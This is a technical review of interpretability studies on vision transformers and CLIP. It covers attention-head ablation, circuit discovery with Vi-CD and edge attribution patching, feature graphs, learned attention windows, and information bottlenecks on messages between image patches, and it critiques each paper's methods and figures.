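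Interference is one of four relations between heads that the study describes. Expert heads respond strongly to regions that matter for the task, such as letters. Collaborating heads cover different parts of an object, such as a dog's ears and eyes. Redundant heads attend to much the same regions. Removing them barely changed the model's overall attention pattern, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads distorted it. The study illustrates these relations largely with attention maps, but two heads with similar maps can still copy different information, so the maps alone don't establish that one head can replace the other.

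*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) also locates and ablates heads that carry misleading cues. It reports a gain of over 50% in worst-group accuracy compared with other methods that avoid retraining. But it may not always be possible to separate harmful heads from useful ones. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) scored CLIP's heads by how consistently each one responds to a single concept. The high-scoring heads were essential for performance, but they also often encoded spurious correlations, including social biases.

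### When other heads compensate

Ablating one head at a time can miss heads that matter. The clearest numbers come from vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied cases where the picture conflicts with what the model has learned about the world, and looked for the heads that push the model towards the learned answer. It found 21 in Qwen-VL 7B. Of the answers that changed when the study ablated all 21 together, 85.5% did not change when it ablated any one of them alone. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

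Each single ablation reduced the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, which was often too little to change the answer. Measuring the change in the score therefore finds more of the contributing heads than counting changed answers does.

Another remedy is to ablate many heads at once. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) switches off 75% of the heads at a time, so fewer remain to compensate for a missing one. When more than 50% were switched off at a time, the method needed fewer heads to account for the model's behaviour equally well. However, a model with three quarters of its heads switched off may behave unlike the intact one, a problem shared by tests that hide most of an image.

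### Vi-CD: from components to connections

Removing a head cuts it off from every later component, so this test can't show whether the head matters only because one particular MLP uses its output. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the connections between components. Its method, Vi-CD, adapts a technique from language models to vision transformers.

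A vision transformer can be treated as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the class scores. Because of the residual stream, the input to any component is a sum with one term for each earlier component, and each term is an edge of the graph. A researcher can replace a head's term in the input to one component and leave that head's contribution to all other components intact.

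To keep the number of edges manageable, the 12 heads of a layer share one input node. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads then has 2,041 edges, compared with 11,611 if every head had its own input. As a result, a circuit can show that layer 8's attention needs the output of an earlier head, but not which of layer 8's heads needs it.

For each class, Vi-CD uses 128 correctly classified photos and copies with the object painted out, as in the zebra example. It then goes through the edges in order:

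1. Replace the edge's contribution with the one from the painted-out photo.
2. Measure how much the score for the class changes.
3. If the change is below a threshold, leave the replacement in place for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore the edge and count it as part of the circuit.

Suppose removing one edge lowers the "zebra" score by 0.01 and removing another lowers it by 0.4. With the ViT-B threshold for zebras, about 0.055, the search drops the first edge and keeps the second. (An appendix states the rule the other way round, which must be a slip.)

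Żukowska and colleagues then check whether the model still recognises zebras when only the circuit's edges carry information from the original photo. They measure this by accuracy rather than by the score that guided the search. In a supervised ViT-B, accuracy was nearly perfect with less than 10% of the edges, or about 200.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variant EAP-IG are faster than Vi-CD, which must run the model again for each edge it tests. EAP estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, without making the swaps. It multiplies the difference between a sender's outputs in the two runs by the gradient of the score at the receiver. This estimate can be inaccurate because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and painting out a zebra is a large change. EAP-IG reduces the error by averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs. On ViT-B, EAP did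 little better than removing edges at random. EAP-IG did better, but needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD for similar accuracy. Using 10 points instead of 3 in EAP-IG made only a marginal difference.

The accuracy test uses only photos of the target class, so a circuit that pushed every image towards "zebra" would pass it. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits of two classes and using the merged circuit to tell photos of the two apart, which they report works without further training. This is a useful check, though telling a church from a parachute is much easier than choosing among 1,000 classes.

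### Do similar classes share circuits?

Żukowska and colleagues measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in either. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for the Pembroke corgi overlapped much more with the circuit for the Cardigan corgi, a similar breed, than with the circuits for revolvers or fish. The revolver circuit overlapped most with the circuits for rifles. The model therefore seems to reuse connections for classes that look alike or have related meanings.

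Circuits for the same class also differ between runs on different samples of photos. The overlaps were 0.6 to 0.8, which means that two circuits of 200 edges each would share 150 to 178 edges. 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable, and using more photos made the circuits more consistent.

Redundancy would produce this variation. If two edges carry the same signal about stripes, the search can remove the one it tests first without affecting the output, but must then keep the other. Small differences between samples can also push an edge above or below the threshold, which changes the outcome for edges tested later. Żukowska and colleagues conclude that the search finds a range of plausible circuits for a class, not a single true one. An edge's absence from one circuit is therefore weak evidence that the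 model doesn't use it.

They also used circuits to change the model's behaviour. In one attack, writing on a photo misleads CLIP. They searched for the edges that carry this effect, estimated the direction in which writing shifts the vectors along these edges, and subtracted it.

| Writing added to the photo | Attack success (%) | Accuracy on clean photos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One large text | 39.1 → 2.8 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
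| Many small texts | 39.4 → 1.6 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Text along the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The fall in attack success is less impressive than it looks, because the table reports results at the intervention strength that cuts it by 90%. The last column is the informative one, showing that the intervention lowers accuracy only slightly for writing inside the photo but much more for writing along the border. Intervening on random edges reduced attack success much less for a similar loss of accuracy.

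Another test used circuits to make CLIP less likely to match harmless photos with captions that mention weapons. Intervening on the circuits for three weapon classes lowered the error rate from 11.7% to about 5%, but intervening on random sets of edges of the same size lowered it to about 9%. So about 40% of the improvement came from disturbing the model at all, and the rest was specific to the circuits.

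### Following features from layer to layer

We can know that the zebra's score depends on a particular head and MLP without knowing what passes between them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) leaves heads and MLPs out of the graph. It trains sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. The autoencoders' features, such as "green" or "round", are the nodes, and the edges join features in neighbouring layers.

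The method estimates each edge's importance using gradients corrected to reduce noise. It starts from the class score and keeps the most important features in the last layer. It then works back to the input, keeping the features in each layer that matter most to those kept in the layer above. For a photo of a Granny Smith apple, the early layers of a ViT-B/16 contributed mainly green-colour features. Round shapes appeared at layer 6, round fruit by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths at layer 9.

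The model's developers tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images by replacing features with their typical values. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, keeping only the circuit preserved 94.1% of the class score in the supervised ViT, 85.1% in DINOv2 and 82.3% in CLIP, compared with 27% to 30% for randomly chosen features. Removing the circuit destroyed almost all of the score, but removing random features also destroyed 78% to 90% of it, so keeping only the circuit is a much more informative test here than removing it.

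The circuits also exposed a misleading cue. ImageNet's "freight car" photos often contain graffiti, and the circuit for one such photo included a graffiti feature. Switching off one misleading feature for each of seven classes raised the score for telling real objects from photos with only the misleading cue from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.1 points. A method that examines all the training images of a class reached 0.917, so a single photo was enough to find most of the problem.

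To get graphs this small, the method averages each feature over all patches. This made it about 200 times faster than computing gradients separately for hundreds of tokens. But a feature with an activation of 196 on one patch and 0 elsewhere has the same average as one with an activation of 1 on all 196 patches. So the graph shows that "green" contributes to "Granny Smith", but not whether the green patches are on the apple or the tablecloth.

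The paper acknowledges that it captures the role of attention only indirectly. An edge from "green" in layer 5 to "green" in layer 6 may mean that attention copied the colour to other patches, or only that the residual stream carried it to the next layer at the same patch. The second case may be common, since many of the strongly connected features had similar vectors.

### An edge between components is not an edge between patches

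Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, built similar graphs for CLIP and DINOv2 from MLP features, also averaging over patches. Using icons for abstract ideas, they found, for example, that CLIP connects an icon to "angry" through features for fire and faces. Adding strong noise to the features that carried half of the traced contribution cut the probability of the right word about sevenfold. The same noise on random features had a far smaller effect, so these features matter to the prediction.

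However, the circuit nearly restored the original score only when Ding and colleagues also kept the most active 3% to 4% of the features outside it. They caution that the paths they found may not be the only causal ones.

None of these graphs shows which patches exchange information. When Vi-CD replaces the edge from a head in layer 5 to the MLP in layer 8, it replaces the head's output for every token at once. The circuit is therefore the same whether the edge matters because the head moves information from the zebra's stripes to its face or to the class token.

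In principle, a researcher could make a finer swap by replacing only the term A(i,j) v(j) in a head's result. But a search like Vi-CD's would then need a run of the model for each of the 5.6 million terms in one image. The result would also hold for only that image, because the zebra's face covers different patches in the next photo. A circuit, by contrast, can be shared by 128 photos.

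## How much exchange between patches does classification need?

Testing 5.6 million connections one at a time is impractical, but a researcher can cut most of them at once and measure how far accuracy falls. Doing this to a trained model shows what that model relies on. To learn what the task requires, the researcher has to train the model with those connections cut, so that it can find another way to recognise the dog.

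### Cutting connections after training

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) tested trained models by blocking attention between patches more than a set number of rows or columns apart, while still letting the class token exchange information with every patch. ImageNet accuracy fell only gradually as the permitted distance shrank. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen pairs usually reduced accuracy much more, so these models rely more on attention between nearby patches than between distant ones. The exception was a large ViT trained on ImageNet alone, which fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that such models don't develop local heads in their early layers.

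The study removed all attention between patches in some layers of a ViT-B/16 trained on the 300 million images of JFT, keeping only the exchange with the class token. Doing this in the last few layers hardly affected accuracy, but doing it in the first ones lowered accuracy considerably. Part of this result follows from the architecture, since patch-to-patch attention in the very last layer can't affect the class scores. The class token's vector also changed slowly in early layers and quickly in late ones, which suggests that late layers mostly collect information already computed in the patch tokens.

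These models learned with full attention and had no chance to adapt, so the losses probably overstate what a restriction has to cost.

### Scoring a pair of patches

Ma and colleagues scored the connections between patches before cutting any. In a trained ViT-B/16, they noticed that attention between two patches on the same object varied a lot from layer to layer, while attention between an object patch and a background patch stayed low. They took the variation as a sign that a pair matters.

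For a given pair of patches, let A(l,h) be the attention weight in head h of layer l. The variance over the layers is

V(h) = mean over layers of (A(l,h) − a(h))²

where a(h) is head h's average weight for the pair. This gives 12 numbers per pair in ViT-B/16, one for each head. Averaging them blurred the edges of the region that a patch interacts with, so Ma and colleagues took a second variance, this time over the heads:

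U = mean over heads of (V(h) − v)²

where v is the average of the 12 values of V(h). A high U is supposed to mean that the pair's interaction is important.

A model with two layers and two heads shows a problem with this. Suppose a pair has these weights:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Head 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The average of V is 0.02, and both heads are 0.02 away from it, so U = 0.0004. If we swap the labels of the two heads in layer 2, head 1 has the weights 0.1 and 0.3, head 2 has 0.3 and 0.5, and V is 0.01 for both, so U = 0. The model is still the same. Nothing connects head 1 of one layer to head 1 of the next, because the numbering only records the order in which the code stores the heads.

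The score therefore depends partly on arbitrary labels, but it is probably not pure noise. A pair whose weights are close to zero everywhere gets a U close to zero under any numbering, so U should at least distinguish pairs that never receive much attention from those that sometimes do. But the pair's average or largest weight would do that too, and Ma and colleagues don't compare U with either or shuffle the labels to see how much the ranking changes. U also misses steady attention, since a pair with a weight of 0.5 in every head of every layer scores 0.

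### Attention windows

To check the score, Ma and colleagues used it to decide which patches may exchange information. Of the 196 × 196 = 38,416 ordered pairs of patches in a 14 × 14 grid, they kept those with the highest U. Each patch attends only within a window, the smallest rectangle that contains it and all its kept partners. If a patch in row 5, column 3 has a single partner in row 6, column 10, its window is two rows by eight columns, or 16 patches. A patch without partners attends only to itself.

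They then trained a ViT-B/16 with these windows in every layer.

| Pairs kept by score | Pairs inside the windows | Share of all pairs | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary ViT) | 38,416 | 100% | 81.20 |
| 50% | 38,334 | 99.8% | 81.62 |
| 20% | 10,283 | 26.8% | 81.25 |
| 10% | 8,866 | 23.1% | 81.90 |
| 5% | 6,801 | 17.7% | 80.60 |
| 2.5% | 4,971 | 12.9% | 78.28 |

Ma and colleagues emphasise the fourth row, where the model uses 23% of the connections and gains 0.7 points. The second row casts doubt on that gain, because there the windows remove only 82 of 38,416 connections and accuracy still rises by 0.42 points. Removing so few connections probably didn't cause the rise. The 81.20% baseline comes from the official ViT code, so a difference in the training runs or chance is a more likely cause. Measured against the second row, the best model is ahead by 0.28 points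 and the model with 27% of the connections is behind by 0.37. The table does support the conclusion that the model can lose about three quarters of its connections without a clear change in accuracy, and that accuracy begins to fall when around 18% are left.

Retraining here meant only 15 more epochs (passes through the data), starting from weights pretrained with full attention on the larger ImageNet set of 14 million images. The models could therefore have kept what they learned from full exchange between patches.

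Ma and colleagues also computed the windows for each image with a fully trained ViT that had processed the whole image, so the shape of the windows can carry information about it. For example, if windows tend to be small on the object and large on the background, they give the restricted model a hint about where the object is before it processes any patches. The tables also don't include random windows of the same size or plain squares around each patch, so the results show that these windows are good enough, but not that using the score to choose them made them so.

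### Indiscriminative patches and the responsive field

The scores of all pairs form a matrix in which row i shows how patch i relates to the others, and column j shows how the others relate to patch j. Ma and colleagues found that some columns have high values throughout, meaning that the corresponding patches affect everything from the background to the main object. They call these indiscriminative patches and note that most lie in empty parts of the background. These patches resemble high-norm tokens, but Ma and colleagues didn't measure the norms of the token vectors.

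They find these patches by selecting the columns with the lowest variance. This rule doesn't quite match the description, because a column with 0.002 in every row has zero variance, but so does a column of zeros, which belongs to a patch with no measured effect on any patch. The selected set probably mixes patches that broadcast to the whole image with patches that have almost no effect.

Multiplying the tokens of these patches by zero in every layer, during training and testing, raised the accuracy of the windowed model with 23% of the connections from 81.90% to 82.09% when a tenth of the patches were dropped, and to 82.40% when a fifth were. With half of them dropped, accuracy fell to 80.62%. Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to removing a bias specific to each image, which leads the model to memorise images instead of learning general patterns. They may be right, but if the columns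 include patches that hardly take part, a simpler explanation is that dropping them removed some empty background. Wu and colleagues also improved accuracy by removing their lowest-scoring patches, but their score has a quite different basis.

A patch's responsive field is made up of the patches in its window, minus the indiscriminative ones. Ma and colleagues describe the field by its size and its direction, which they show as an arrow. If the field reaches five columns to the right of the patch and two to the left, and equally far up and down, the arrow points right. In a photo, the fields tended to be small on the main object and large on the background, and the arrows tended to point towards the object. They conclude that the field depends on the meaning of the image.

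Geometry alone would produce some of this pattern. A patch at the left edge has nothing to its left, so its arrow can only point right. If every patch attended evenly to the whole image, the arrows would point to the centre from every side. Photographers tend to put the subject in the centre, so these arrows would often point to the subject too. The same edge effect distorts attention distance. To isolate the effect of meaning, one could look at photos with the object in a corner.

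### The window-free transformer

Taking windows from a trained model is inconvenient because that model has to process every image first. Ma and colleagues therefore built a window-free transformer, WinfT, which predicts its own windows. In each layer, it averages the query–key products over the heads, turns them into values between 0 and 1, and keeps the patches whose value is above the average of their row. An additional training loss pushes these values to match the responsive fields from the ordinary ViT. After training, WinfT no longer needs the ordinary ViT.

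| Patch size and image size | Ordinary ViT (%) | WinfT (%) | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels, 224 | 74.46 | 78.74 | 38% |
| 32 pixels, 384 | 81.28 | 84.33 | 42% |
| 16 pixels, 224 | 81.20 | 83.11 | 44% |
| 16 pixels, 384 | 83.61 | 84.62 | 41% |

The gains range from 1.01 to 4.28 points and are largest for the coarsest grid, which has 49 patches. On photographs of 200 bird species, WinfT scored 0.28 points higher than the ordinary model while keeping about a third of the pairs.

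The improvement is more consistent than with fixed windows, but its cause is less clear. The additional loss gives every patch a target from a trained model, and Ma and colleagues compare the procedure to distillation, in which one network learns from the output of another. Distillation can raise accuracy whether or not attention is restricted. Training with the additional loss but no mask would show how much the mask contributes.

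The mask in WinfT may not block anything. The published formula multiplies the scores of excluded patches by zero before the softmax, and since the exponential of 0 is 1, those patches still get a share of the attention. Covert and colleagues instead set such scores to a very large negative number. Suppose a patch has scores of 2, −1 and −3 for three patches, and the mask keeps only the first. Without the mask, the other two get 5% of the attention between them. With the mask, the scores are 2, 0 and 0, and the two excluded patches get 21%. The code may differ from the formula, but if it doesn't, the last column of the table counts pairs whose scores the model set to zero, and information can still pass between them.

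### Do the connections have to be the right ones?

Other groups have restricted attention in ways unrelated to U. *Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors* (Kang and Rocha Neto, 2025) lets each token attend only to the k tokens with the highest scores. A ViT-Base with k = 25, about an eighth of the tokens, reached 81.64% on ImageNet, compared with 80.94% for full attention trained under the same conditions. Some of the gain may come from another change, because the layer also learns a separate weight for each rank, so that the best match counts differently from the tenth best. KVT, a simpler top-k method, did worse at every k tested.

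Choosing the highest scores requires computing all of them, and it guarantees that the discarded weights are small. *Fibottention* (Rahimian, Govind and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes the permitted pairs in advance. It numbers the patches row by row, so in a 14 × 14 grid the next patch to the right is 1 away and the patch below is 14 away. Each head computes only the pairs whose distance is in a set sequence, which varies by head and grows like the Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on). Most permitted pairs are therefore close together and a few are far apart. The heads together compute about 2% of all possible pairs. Models with this pattern matched full attention on ImageNet and beat it on the small CIFAR image sets.

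The pattern is the same for every photo, so it can't depend on where the dog is. This considerably weakens the case for Ma and colleagues' score. If a fixed pattern with a tenth as many connections does as well as full attention, then good accuracy with 23% of the connections is not evidence that a method has found the important ones.

The choice of connections also seems to matter. When Rahimian and colleagues masked random pairs on CIFAR, accuracy fell steadily as they masked more. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) seems to contradict this. It let each patch of a ViT-Tiny attend to its best matches among a random set of candidates, which beat full attention on CIFAR for every number of neighbours it tried. This is probably because a patch can still pick the useful candidates by their content, whereas a random mask fixes its connections regardless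 of content. I expect random windows to fall somewhere in between, but nobody seems to have run that control on ImageNet with Ma and colleagues' setup.

### Almost no exchange

A model can classify images well with only local exchange between patches. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (Yu, Si and colleagues, 2022) tests IdentityFormer, a network that keeps the transformer's layers but leaves out the attention step. The largest version, with 73 million parameters, scored 80.4% on ImageNet, compared with about 81% for an ordinary ViT-B. Some exchange remains, because the network has four convolutions that shrink the grid between groups of layers and combine neighbouring positions. Through these convolutions, each of the final 49 positions draws on a square 63 pixels wide, or about 8% of the photo.

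In the later layers only, mixing the positions with a random matrix that stays fixed during training raised accuracy to 81.4%. The matrix's weights are fairly even, because the code draws numbers between 0 and 1 and applies a softmax, so no weight in a row is more than 2.7 times as large as another. Each position therefore gets roughly the average of the whole image, and even this crude summary adds a point of accuracy. Averaging each position with its neighbours raised accuracy further, to 82.6%. The best model in the family, which uses convolutions in the early layers and attention in the later ones, reached 85.5%.

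### A price on every message

Murphy removed all exchange between patches and then restored it gradually. He used a ViT-Tiny, with 12 layers of three heads, on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The model classifies from the average of the patch vectors rather than from a class token, so without attention it scores each patch separately and averages the scores. This version classified 69.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 78.2% for the ordinary ViT-Tiny, so exchange between patches adds nine percentage points here.

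To control how much patches exchange, Murphy put a bottleneck on the output of each of the 36 heads, just before the model adds it to the residual stream. For each patch, a small network converts the head's output into several pairs of a mean μ and a spread σ. The model randomly draws one number from each pair's normal distribution, and a second small network converts these numbers back into an output for the residual stream.

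The cost of a message is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and spread 1. For a single number, it is

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every patch, the KL divergence from a standard normal is 0, and the receiver gets pure noise that carries no information about the image. With μ = 1 and σ = 1, the divergence is 0.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the message is much clearer and the divergence is 2.3 nats. Averaged over patches, the divergence is an upper limit on the information that gets through.

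Training minimises the usual classification error plus β times the total penalty on messages, so a larger β discourages messages more strongly. Murphy trained a separate model for each value of β. As one would hope, accuracy comes within about a percentage point of the ordinary ViT at β = 0 and falls towards that of the model without attention as β grows.

Exchanging very little information between patches improves accuracy surprisingly much. At about one nat for every ten patches, accuracy was one to two points above the version without exchange. At about one nat per patch, or roughly 280 bits (35 bytes) for an image of 196 patches, it was another two points higher. Accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the information, so each further gain takes several times as much information.

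Even these small figures may overstate the exchange. A head's output for a patch includes the patch's own value vector, weighted by the patch's attention to itself, and the bottleneck counts information from that part too. Some of the one nat per patch could be information the patch already had.

Attention makes the patches of an image agree more on its class. Murphy measured how many classes the patches of one image vote for with 1 / Σ p(c)², where p(c) is the share of patches whose top class is c. If half the patches vote "dog" and half "cat", the count is 2. Without attention, the count often exceeded 50 of the 100 classes, and the patches' scores were also more extreme. As β fell, the patches moved smoothly towards agreement. For most images, though, the final class probabilities were similar along the whole range, so averaging many poor votes often gives the right answer, and attention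 matters most for the minority of images where it doesn't.

### Which heads speak first

When messages are penalized very heavily, most heads become inactive. Murphy counted a head as active if it used more than 0.01 nats on at least one patch in the validation set.

| β | Active heads (of 36) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 36 |

The only active head at β = 10 is in the last layer, where it can affect the prediction only because this model averages the patch vectors. It sends less than 0.5 nats to 99% of the patches. One number can usually summarize its message to a patch, so one can sort patches by the sign of that number. Patches with strongly negative messages looked like parts of repeated patterns.

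To test this guess, Murphy took 1,024 images and copied one patch in each to 4, 16 or 64 other places in the image. The more copies there were, the further the message moved in the negative direction, and the head's attention map had high values where the copies were. One active head in the β = 4 model reacted the same way, but another did not. All three models trained at β = 10 from different random starting points had a head that seemed to respond to repetition.

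I find this convincing evidence that the head detects similar patches, with one reservation. Pasting 64 copies replaces up to a third of the image, so the message could also change because the original content is lost. Pasting 64 unrelated patches would have ruled that out. Similarity between patches also makes sense as a first message. A patch of grey texture could be from a wall or an elephant, and one number is enough to convey that the same texture covers half the photo.

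The approach quickly gets harder as β falls and more heads become active. At β = 1, only one of the 14 active heads shared some of the repetition signal, and Murphy found few strong matches between those 14 and the four heads at β = 4. The model with one active head is easy to understand but classifies much worse than an ordinary ViT-Tiny, which is itself a small model on an easy set of classes. Murphy acknowledges that the gap between these sparse models and unrestricted ones is wide, and that average pooling provides an unusually clean starting point.

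### Letting only the class token look

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) removes attention between patches to make the model's predictions easier to explain. In its Hindered Transformer (HiT), only the class token collects information from the patches. The patches themselves attend to nothing, so a patch's vector can't take in information from the rest of the image as it would in an ordinary ViT.

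The final class score is then a sum of contributions from the patches. If the class token gives patch i the weight a(i) in some layer, and w is the classifier's vector for "dog", the patch adds a(i) × (w · v(i)) to the "dog" score in that layer. We can map these contributions without gradients or rollout, and they add up to the score the model computed.

This design lowers accuracy. The base-size HiT reached 75.0% on ImageNet, more than six points below DeiT-B, an ordinary supervised ViT of the same size class. HiT also uses patches of 8 pixels, which give it four times as many tokens, so a lack of detail doesn't explain the gap. Patches still exchange some information through pooling steps that merge tokens. Without these steps, accuracy was 71.5%. After tokens merge, the map can only show the contribution of the group, not of each patch in it.

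A map's contributions can also add up exactly to the class score without showing how much the score would change if a patch were removed. Suppose two patches have attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and their value vectors are worth 4 and 2 to the "dog" score. They contribute 3 and 0.5, for a total of 3.5. If the first patch is removed, the softmax gives all the attention to the second, and the score becomes 2. The drop is 1.5, half of the first patch's contribution in the map. Although the patches no longer exchange information, the softmax still makes the class token's attention to each patch depend on the others.
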